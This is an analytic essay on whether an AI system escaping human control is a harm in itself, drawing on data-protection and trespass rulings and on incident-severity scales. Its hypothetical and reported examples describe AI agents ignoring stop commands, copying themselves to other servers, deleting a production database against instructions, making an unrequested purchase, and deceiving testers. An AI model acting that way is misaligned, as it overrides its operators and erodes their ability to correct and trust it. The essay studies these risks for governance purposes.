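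If the purpose is to collect evidence, it is strange to require an injury, because by the time a loss of control has injured someone, the chance for the most useful warning has passed. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state doesn't intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. It is fair to want to limit the number of reports, but officials could do that without requiring an injury, by judging events on how much they reveal about future danger, as under New York's original wording.

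Compensation is better evidence of what a legal system treats as harm. Courts normally award it to make up for a loss, so a judge who awards it to someone who lost only control must think the control had value.

### German and European rulings on lost data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage when a company breaks the regulation's rules. An introductory passage mentions "loss of control over their personal data" as an example of damage. Judges have had to decide whether people can claim compensation for loss of control alone.

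Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided on 18 November 2024 that people can claim compensation for losing control of their personal data, even if they suffer no further harm. In the case, VI ZR 10/24, outsiders had entered huge numbers of random telephone numbers into Facebook's friend-finding feature, matched the numbers to profiles, and collected the results. In April 2021 somebody published the data of about 533 million users. One of them sued for at least €1,000. A regional court awarded him €250, but an appeal court awarded him nothing because he had not shown that he suffered anything beyond the loss of control itself.

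The Federal Court of Justice overturned the appeal court's decision, holding that even a brief loss of control over one's data can be non-material damage. The user didn't have to show that anyone had misused his data or that he had been anxious about it. The court sent the case back for a new decision and suggested that about €100 would be reasonable for the loss of control alone. A person who could prove real distress might get more.

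They also said that a court setting the amount should consider how sensitive the data was, how many people could see it, how long the loss of control lasted, and whether the person could regain control, for example by changing a telephone number. If so, the trouble and expense of doing that can guide the amount. This method is close to how an economist would price a lost option, and it resembles the distinction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* between losses of control that people can reverse at reasonable cost and those they can't.

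The German judges relied on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which are harder to interpret. In a 2023 case, a man claimed €1,000 from the Austrian postal service because he was upset that it had used statistics to guess his political leanings. The court held that breaking the rules is not in itself damage, but that damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about hackers who took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it, the court held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be damage.

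In January 2024 the court ruled on a case very like case A. An employee at a German electronics shop handed one customer's purchase and paperwork to another man, who had jumped the queue. The papers included the customer's address, income and bank details. Staff got everything back within about half an hour, and the other man had apparently read none of it. The customer sued, and the German court hearing his claim asked the EU's judges how to read the regulation. They answered that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse isn't damage, and that if the other man never learned what was in the papers, the customer couldn't claim merely because he feared they might have been copied.

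In October 2024, in another Bulgarian case, the court accepted that losing control of data for a limited time can be enough to cause non-material damage, even without further tangible consequences, but said the person must show that she actually suffered such damage, however slight. On the German reading, the loss of control is itself the damage, whereas on a stricter reading it can cause damage, such as worry or annoyance, which the claimant still has to prove. A 2025 ruling about a bank that sent a job applicant's salary details to the wrong person does not settle which reading is right, because the court was concerned with negative feelings and required the applicant to show that he had them.

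The two readings differ in the same way as the intrinsic view and the consequence view. If an unnoticed loss of control counts as damage, control has legal value regardless of its effects on anyone's mental state or finances. The harm is psychological if the claimant must have worried about the loss.

### Britain and the United States

The UK Supreme Court took the narrower approach in *Lloyd v Google* in 2021. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, accused Google of secretly tracking iPhone users in 2011 and 2012 to sell targeted advertising. He wanted to claim for more than four million people and suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. To avoid proving what had happened to each person, he argued that they had all lost control of their data and that this alone entitled them to compensation.

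The judges unanimously rejected Lloyd's claim. The Data Protection Act 1998 gave compensation to people who suffered damage *because of* a breach, and the judges took this to mean that the damage had to be separate from the breach, either financial loss or distress. Lloyd's argument treated the breach itself as the damage. The judges added that without evidence of what Google had done with an individual's data, nobody could say that the person was entitled to any compensation.

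But the ruling was mainly about the wording of one statute, which the UK has since replaced. Lord Leggatt, who gave the judgment, accepted that English courts can compensate people for loss of control in a different kind of claim, for misuse of private information. In 2015 victims of phone hacking by Mirror Group newspapers won between £72,500 and £260,250 each, partly on that basis. The Court of Appeal rejected the newspapers' argument that damages should cover only distress. So in English law, whether people can be compensated for loss of control depends on which right they rely on.

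In the United States, the Constitution allows federal courts to decide a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered a "concrete" injury. *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit-reporting company that had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. A jury awarded more than $60 million to a group of 8,185 people. TransUnion had sent misleading reports to businesses about only 1,853 of them during the period the lawsuit covered. The other 6,332 also had false alerts in their files, but no business had seen them.

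By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ruled that those 6,332 people could not claim damages over the alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She was at risk, but she was not harmed in a way that a court could put right with money. The court left open the possibility that someone facing a serious and imminent risk could get an order to prevent it, and that someone who knows about a risk could claim damages if the knowledge itself causes harm. Neither possibility helped people who did not know the alerts existed.

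This is close to the view of Perry and the other philosophers who deny that a pure risk is a harm. In the payroll version of case A, it would mean that staff might get a court order against the company while its agent was loose, but not compensation once the agent was back under control. The ruling, however, is about who may sue in federal court, not about what is bad for people. The majority was partly worried that Congress could otherwise let anyone sue over anything, which is a reason to keep some complaints out of court even if they describe real harms.

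### Trespass without damage

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the majority had misread the history. He argued that courts had traditionally heard claims that someone had violated a person's own rights, even if the violation did no damage, and his main example was trespass.

A person trespasses by deliberately entering someone else's land without permission, and the owner can sue even if nothing was damaged. In *Jacque v Steenberg Homes* (1997), an elderly Wisconsin couple had repeatedly refused to let a company drag a mobile home across their snow-covered field. The company did it anyway and caused no damage. A jury awarded the couple $1 for the trespass and $100,000 to punish the company, and the state's supreme court upheld both sums. The judges thought that a landowner's right to exclude people would mean little if anyone could ignore it by paying a small fine.

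English law treats the loss of personal liberty in much the same way. The House of Lords said in 1988 that someone can be falsely imprisoned without knowing it, for instance by being locked in a room while asleep. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had unlawfully detained two foreign offenders under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. It awarded the men £1 each because officials would have detained them anyway under the published policy.

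These are the clearest legal examples of a wrong that doesn't depend on any further harm. The amounts show that judges also separate the wrong from the loss. They awarded damages because the state had violated the men's rights, but only £1 because the men were no worse off. This gives the intrinsic view limited support, since it better supports the claim that loss of control can *wrong* people whatever happens next than the claim that it harms them.

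In California, trespass law protects land more strictly than computers. A landowner can sue a trespasser who does no damage, but a computer's owner might not be able to. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff, against the company's wishes. The California Supreme Court held that this was not trespass, because the messages neither damaged Intel's computers nor stopped them from working properly. Breaking into a computer can still be a crime, but if an AI agent sat idle on another company's machine, that company might not be able to sue for trespass.

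The law on straying animals may be a better guide to escaped agents, because animals stray without anyone ordering them to. English farmers could once sue without proving damage when a neighbour's cattle strayed onto their land. The Animals Act 1971 replaced that rule with liability for the damage that livestock do and for the reasonable cost of keeping them until the owner collects them. Parliament evidently decided that an animal that strays and returns without causing damage or expense has not injured anyone.

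### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A person whose telephone number leaks has lost control of something she had a right to control. German law calls this right informational self-determination, and the country's Constitutional Court recognised it in 1983. A landowner has a similar right over her field. But most people have no legal right to control a company's AI agent, so they lose no legal power when the company can't stop it. The company does lose one, but it can't sue itself. If the agent in case A copied itself to another firm's server, that firm might have a claim, but only for the intrusion.

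The word "control" also means different things for data and for AI systems. Controlling data means deciding who may see and use it, while controlling an AI system means being able to direct and stop something that acts. Losing control of an agent is more dangerous than losing control of a telephone number, because an escaped agent could start doing damage by itself, whereas a leaked number does nothing until a person dials it. But that greater danger supports the view that losing control is a harm only because of what follows. The leaked number, with its modest dangers and its €100, better shows what courts think control is worth when little else is at stake.

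Courts have ruled on both long and short losses of control over data. The German judges suggested €100 for a loss that could last for years, since nobody can recall data from the whole internet. The EU's Court of Justice advised a German court that a customer whose papers came back unread within half an hour had no claim based only on his fear that someone had copied them. If the EU judges had thought control valuable in itself, they could have counted the half-hour's loss as damage, however small. Their answer depended on whether the stranger who had the papers had learned what was in them. By that test, case A probably involves no damage either.

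Case C is much further from anything a court has decided. Everyone alive would have lost the power to correct the same system, and each person's share of that power would be tiny or, in law, zero. Lloyd's claim failed partly because he claimed that millions of people had suffered an identical loss. In case C the loss would be identical, but it would belong to the public as a whole. Governments sometimes sue on the public's behalf, for instance over a polluted river. To sue over an AI system that harmed nobody, they would first need a law giving the public a right to have such systems kept under human control.

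## How each view grades the same events

A judge can decline to put a value on lost control, but officials who receive reports of AI incidents have to compare them. They must decide, for example, whether to deal first with an agent that ignored its operators for six hours or an obedient one that did $2 million of damage. In October 2025 Francesca Gomez, a founder of the AI safety organisation Wiser Human with a background in risk management, published a post titled "We need a harm severity impact scale for loss of control". Barrett and colleagues, who thank Gomez for sharing her views, cite the post for the idea that loss of control is "a harm in and of itself".

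Even if that is right, it only shows that loss of control is a harm, not how severe a particular loss is. Grading severity by distress would suit Barrett and colleagues' description of the harm as psychological, but a false rumour of an escape that frightened a million people could then rank above a real escape that nobody noticed. Someone who wants people to prevent loss of control regardless of its other consequences presumably thinks the real escape is worse. To reflect that, the grading would have to measure the control that people lost, for example by how long they went without it and how hard it was to get back.

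### Hazards and losses

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) separates losses from the hazards that could lead to them, so people can sort events without first agreeing on what harm is. A loss is anything "unacceptable to the stakeholders of a system". At a level crossing, a train hitting a car is a loss, while a barrier stuck open is only a hazard.

Whether analysts class an event as a loss or a hazard depends on whose losses they are trying to prevent. Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. They list one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, a bomb threat that nobody identifies. If the agency couldn't correct the agent for a month, but nobody planned a bombing in that time, the analysts would record no loss. They would also record none if the agent had spent that month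 reading the messages of people unconnected to terrorism, even though those people might consider this a loss.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the 2026 study that lists loss of human agency or control as a loss, uses a different invented case, in which an AI company's own coding agents can change its software. The study deliberately takes the company's point of view. It treats the loss of human agency over critical infrastructure, or over the planet, as a loss for society that would need its own analysis. It also warns that other analysts could plausibly draw up different lists from the same material.

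The study also defines loss of control partly by its consequences. Under this definition, a company loses control when it can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm to the company or society. This is narrower than the EU code's definition. A company that took six hours to stop an agent would meet the code's definition, but would meet the study's only if that delay might have allowed serious harm.

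### Grading by damage in dollars

Stix and colleagues went beyond sorting events and estimated what some of them would cost. They searched 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost, either from a published figure or by a rough calculation. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion. Four scenarios ended in human extinction, which they estimated would cost $550 trillion.

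They gave each scenario two scores. Severity covers how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence covers how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones up again. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both, because worse disasters generally cost more and so do longer ones, as studies of blackouts and heatwaves suggest. The formula is:

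Score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. Every tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. Stix and colleagues then divided the range into three degrees:

- *Deviation* covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, with damage below about $1.4 billion (a score of 62).
- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
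- *Strict loss of control* covers events that are as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

The $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that $1 billion for inflation. The same assessment set the threshold at only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, which would have put the line at 54.

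Case A did $20,000 of damage and scores 29. Case B did $2 million and scores 43. Both scores are well inside the deviation range, and Stix and colleagues don't regard deviations as loss of control. They give two real examples: an AI coding tool deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues accept that a literal reading of the EU code would cover both events. They reject that reading partly because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. They also worry that a definition covering every lapse would lead to "crying wolf".

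This threshold is reasonable for people planning for national emergencies, but it makes loss of control depend on the amount of damage. If two agents escaped in the same way and resisted shutdown for the same time, but only one reached a bank's servers, only that one would count. Stix and colleagues support their threshold by noting that none of the 12 scenarios falls below it. But they charted only scenarios with a cost estimate and considered only negative outcomes, so a harmless escape was unlikely to appear. Writers on the dangers of future AI also tend to describe disasters. The lack of low-damage scenarios is therefore weak evidence of what "loss of control" means.

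Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to score severity and persistence, because most of the scenarios said little about how long the harm would last. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both, and the persistence score doesn't distinguish a brief loss of control from a permanent one. Even a better measure of persistence wouldn't help with case C, because persistence in their sense is about harm that people can't interrupt. The people in case C can't correct the system, but it isn't doing any harm.

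The formula gives no score for case C, because zero has no logarithm. Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment because they consider its effects too uncertain for their method. Leaving it out is honest, since any dollar figure would be a guess, but it excludes the events that matter most on the intrinsic view. A reader could easily mistake a missing score for a low one. Stix and colleagues accept that cost may not be the best measure, and suggest that researchers could instead rate each affected person's health on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers could try rating each person's control over their own life the same way.

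### Grading by kind of harm

Another approach is to grade each kind of harm separately, as MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* does. It uses a language model to read reports of incidents in a public database and rate 13 kinds of harm, each on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The original ten categories follow a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They include physical harm, property damage, financial loss and human rights, according to MIT's description of an earlier version. The other three, added later, are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

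Among these categories, lost control fits most naturally under human rights or psychological harm. The grader's choice between them depends on what they already believe. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves could rate case C as a catastrophic violation of human rights, while someone who thinks the system merely serves people well would rate it negligible in every category. Case A would probably register only as a small financial loss. The negligible level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so a trivial rights violation and no violation can get the same rating.

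The tracker rates individual incidents, and MIT acknowledges that this misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. It would also miss the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because there might be no single incident to rate.

Grading a violation of rights doesn't require putting a figure on the damage. Under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character" (how far anyone can put it right). A company that takes villagers' land by fraud has a severe impact on their rights even if the land was worth little.

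Two of these factors are easy to apply to the loss of control in cases A and C. In case A, few people were affected and the operators put things right the same day. In case C, the loss affects everyone and nobody can ever put it right. People with different views of control could agree on all of that, but they would disagree about scale. They would have to settle the philosophical dispute before they could say how grave it is to lose the power to correct a system that never needs correcting. So people using a rights-based method can grade lost control without putting a price on it, but only after someone has decided that the loss is worth grading.

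Some scales combine lost control and damage in one grade. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out warning signs for governments and companies. Its publisher, the Institute for Security and Technology, describes level 5 as a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" with ineffective corrective measures and harm at scale. That description fits the disasters most people have in mind. It only partly fits case C, where the controls are broken but the harm is absent, or a catastrophe that an obedient system causes on somebody's orders. A grader would have to guess whether lost control or harm matters more in either event.

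### The three cases side by side

Suppose the agent in case A was dangerous, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage during the six hours. The expected damage was then $1 million, and the $20,000 investigation brings the expected cost to $1.02 million, which scores 41 on Stix and colleagues' formula. The table gives the scores under this assumption in brackets.

| What the grade measures | Case A | Case A with the $10 billion risk | Case B | Case C |
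|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | $20,000 (29) | $20,000 (29) | $2 million (43) | None (no score) |
| Expected harm, judged during the event | $20,000 (29) | About $1 million (41) | $2 million (43) | None (no score) |
| Option value lost | Little or none | Up to $1 million | None | None |
| Control lost, on the intrinsic view | Six hours, over an agent with little power | Six hours, over an agent with great power | None | Permanent, over a system with power over everyone |

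Case B is the worst by realised harm, and case C isn't bad at all. Grading by lost control reverses the order. People who hold the intrinsic view think lost control and damage are both bad, so to rank the cases overall they need to know how much damage is as bad as a given loss of control. For case A to be worse than case B, six hours without a working stop command would have to be worse than $1.98 million of damage, or more than $330,000 an hour.

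Hardly anyone would pay that to recover control of an agent that was certain to sit idle. The amounts people have put on losing control are far lower, though they come from different settings. The German court suggested about €100 for losing control of personal data, and Ferreira and colleagues' French participants wanted about one euro for giving up a decision. Most people who hold the intrinsic view could therefore agree with everyone else that case B was worse than case A. They disagree with the consequence view mainly over case C, where the loss of control is permanent and universal and there is no damage to compare it with.

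As in the payroll example, the option value is the expected damage that a reliable stop command would have prevented, so its row repeats the $1 million from the row above.

### How far the grades depend on guesses

The ranking by expected harm could easily change. If the chance of the $10 billion disaster were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of case A would be $2.02 million, and it would rank just above case B. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, case A could score anywhere from 34 to 47. Uuk and colleagues' review of the evidence gives no reason to think such a probability can be estimated even to within a factor of two, so an official who ranks the risky version of case A just below case B is assuming more precision than anyone has.

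Case C changes even more. Its expected harm is zero only because the case stipulates that the system will always be benign. If there were instead a one-in-a-million chance that it would eventually wipe out humanity, the expected damage would be $550 million, using Stix and colleagues' figure of $550 trillion for extinction. That scores 59, well above case B. No real assessor could rule out a one-in-a-million chance, so anyone grading an actual system of this kind by expected harm would put it near the top of the list. Supporters of the intrinsic view would put it there too, so the two groups could agree on what to do about it even though their reasons differ.

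The assessment also depends on when it is made. While the agent was loose, the risky version of case A had an expected cost of about $1 million. By the evening, once the operators had shut the agent down and found nothing damaged, the cost was $20,000. Both figures are correct. Officials deciding whether to wake up an emergency team need the first, and an accountant working out what the episode cost needs the second.

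Stix and colleagues' formula is also easy to misuse with probabilities. To reach 41, a grader has to average the damage in dollars and then convert the result into a score. Someone who converted first would average a score of 29 with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a score of 68 and still get about 29, so the $10 billion risk would barely affect the result. Adding scores is also misleading. A hundred repeats of case A would do $2 million of damage in total and score 43, the same as one case B, but adding their separate scores would give about 2,900.

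MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* avoids some of this by plotting expected severity and the likelihood of significant harm on separate axes. It shows experts' judgments of 24 AI risks, with and without measures to reduce those risks. A certain loss of $1 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected cost, but they would be far apart on such a chart. The difference matters to anyone who could absorb the first loss but not the second.

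### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose a regulator scored the risky version of case A by adding points for the lost control to points for the expected damage. On the consequence view, this would wrongly count the damage twice, because the lost control was bad only because of the damage it might have caused. On the option-value view, it would also be double counting, except for any points given for lost chances to put the agent to better use.

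On the intrinsic view, losing control is bad apart from its effects, so the regulator can legitimately add points for the loss of control to points for the damage. Similarly, a burglary victim can list both the broken window and the stolen television, because each would be a loss without the other. Whether the regulator has double-counted therefore depends on which view is right.

The regulator can at least be consistent. If they are unsure whether they are counting lost control separately, they can ask how many points they would give case C. If they would give it none, because the system will never do any harm, they don't think lost control is bad in itself, and they shouldn't add points for it to the expected damage in case A. If they would give case C a high score, they can add points for lost control in case A too, but very few, because the loss lasted only six hours.

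Some double counting is a mistake on every view. One of the eight hazards in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is a set of dependencies that "prevent safe rollback or shutdown". The study links this hazard to three losses: reputation, revenue, and human agency or control. If a company couldn't switch off an agent without taking down its own website, a scorer who gave points for every relevant entry on the lists of hazards and losses would count the same problem twice, as a hazard and as a loss of control. The study doesn't do this, since it uses the lists to trace causes and not to produce a total, but people who borrow them for grading easily could.

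Adding expected damage to the damage that then occurs is another such mistake. If the agent in case A had gone on to do the $10 billion of damage, the total cost would have been $10 billion plus the cost of the investigation. The $1 million of expected damage was only an estimate, made before anyone knew the outcome. Even Placani thinks that a gunshot victim's injury includes the risk that led to it.

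### False alarms

If every lapse of control is a harm, companies may have many harms to report. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, and in one task out of 10,000 an agent keeps working for a few minutes after someone tells it to stop. That makes ten lapses a day, or 3,650 a year. Nearly all would be trivial, and officials who had to read about them all might overlook a serious one.

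*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes several ways this could go wrong inside a company. People who keep seeing warnings that turn out to be harmless gradually stop responding to them. The relevant signal may also get lost among routine data. After someone has shut down a system that was working properly, colleagues may be slower to order or carry out the next shutdown, so a false alarm can make a later loss of control harder to end.

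The intrinsic view doesn't require treating every lapse as an emergency, though this is a good objection to doing so. Supporters of the view can say that an agent that runs on for three minutes does harm, but too little to report. But they can't set the reporting threshold by damage alone, because a permanent loss of control might then fall below it.

Ignoring small lapses is risky too. Stix and colleagues admit that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", early signs of a much worse loss of control. They also describe loss of control as creeping, because it may be hard to tell when people lost it, and the damage may come much later. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' publisher likewise expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. A company could watch for such signs by counting minor lapses automatically and alerting a person only when the rate rises or a new kind appears.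 This would also suit the consequence view, since the count would be evidence about future damage whether or not each lapse was a harm.

### Late responses

Grading only by realised harm has the opposite fault. In the fifth hour of case A, the agent had done no damage, so its grade would have been zero even though a $10 billion disaster was still possible, and it would have stayed at zero until the disaster began. In the composite AI company that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes, people review flagged activity about half an hour after an agent has finished. That is already a long time for software, and waiting for damage would make the delay longer.

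Years without an accident can also lead a government to relax its rules, Barrett and colleagues write, because it mistakes luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary. They draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that controls often decay as organisations grow complacent, until some ordinary event exposes several weaknesses at once. Officials who recorded only damage would have nothing to record while the controls decayed.

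None of this counts against the consequence view. The objection works only against people who confuse what makes an event bad with what should prompt a response. Someone who cares only about damage still has good reason to act before it happens, and can do so on the basis of expected harm. Similarly, under the UN's principles, companies that can't address every impact on human rights at once should begin with those that are most severe or that a delay would make irremediable.

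STPA provides a practical rule for the second of these. For each hazard, the 2026 study sets requirements for three stages. A company must avoid building a system that it can't safely shut down. If it finds that it has built one, it must restore safe shutdown before the system takes any more actions that affect safety. If losses have already occurred, it must stop or isolate the system by other means, such as cutting off its network access, and then redesign it. In case A, the second requirement would have applied from the first ignored command, before anyone knew whether the agent would do damage and without anyone deciding whether the loss of control was itself a harm.

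### Separate scores for control and damage

Seismologists measure an earthquake's size by its magnitude, and its shaking and effects at a particular place by its intensity. A high-magnitude earthquake under an empty desert harms nobody. People who grade AI incidents could similarly give one score for the control people lost and another for the damage.

The control score could reflect which ability people lost (to direct, correct or shut down the system), for how long, what it took to get it back, and how many people's choices the system could affect. Case A would get a low control score and a damage score of 29. Case B would get zero for control and 43 for damage. Case C would get the highest possible control score and no damage score. The two scores together describe the cases better than any single number could, and people with different views could all use them. On the consequence view,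 a high control score is a warning of possible damage. On the option-value view, it means that people may lack choices they will need. On the intrinsic view, it is part of how bad the event was.

The two scores would still tend to rise and fall together, because a system that can affect many people's choices can usually do a lot of damage. The control score has to include the system's power. Otherwise, a runaway chess program on an isolated laptop would score as high as a runaway agent in a power grid, which would be wrong even on the intrinsic view, because only the agent can dominate anyone. The correlation is a problem only if someone adds the two scores without first deciding that lost control is bad in itself.

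Graders would also need to apply the score consistently. MIT reports that its language model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. A control score would need a similar test, and agreement might be harder to reach. Graders can look up the cost of a broken server, but they may disagree about whether an agent that ignored two stop commands and obeyed the third was ever out of control.

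A separate control score might draw attention away from damage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* favors measures that prevent harms over those that only reduce particular hazards. A company could reduce its control score to zero by fitting every agent with a perfect stop button, but its obedient agents could still carry out mistaken instructions like the one in case B. The two scores would have to appear together so that nobody could publicize one and hide the other.

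Some serious events would score low on both loss of control and resulting harm. The UK AI Security Institute's July test is one, because the testers could always switch the model off and nobody was hurt. It was serious because of the model's deception and what that suggested about later models. To capture that, graders would also need to record how much damage they think similar systems might do in future. This estimate would be less certain than the other two entries, which is a good reason to keep it separate.

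With two scores, officials can sometimes rank events without choosing between the views. If an agent escapes for a week and does $3 million of damage, its case is worse than both A and B on either score. But case A has the higher control score and case B the higher damage score. If an official has only one team of investigators and wants to send it to the worse event, she has to decide how much damage would be as bad as six hours of lost control. On the consequence view, the loss of control adds no harm beyond the damage already counted.
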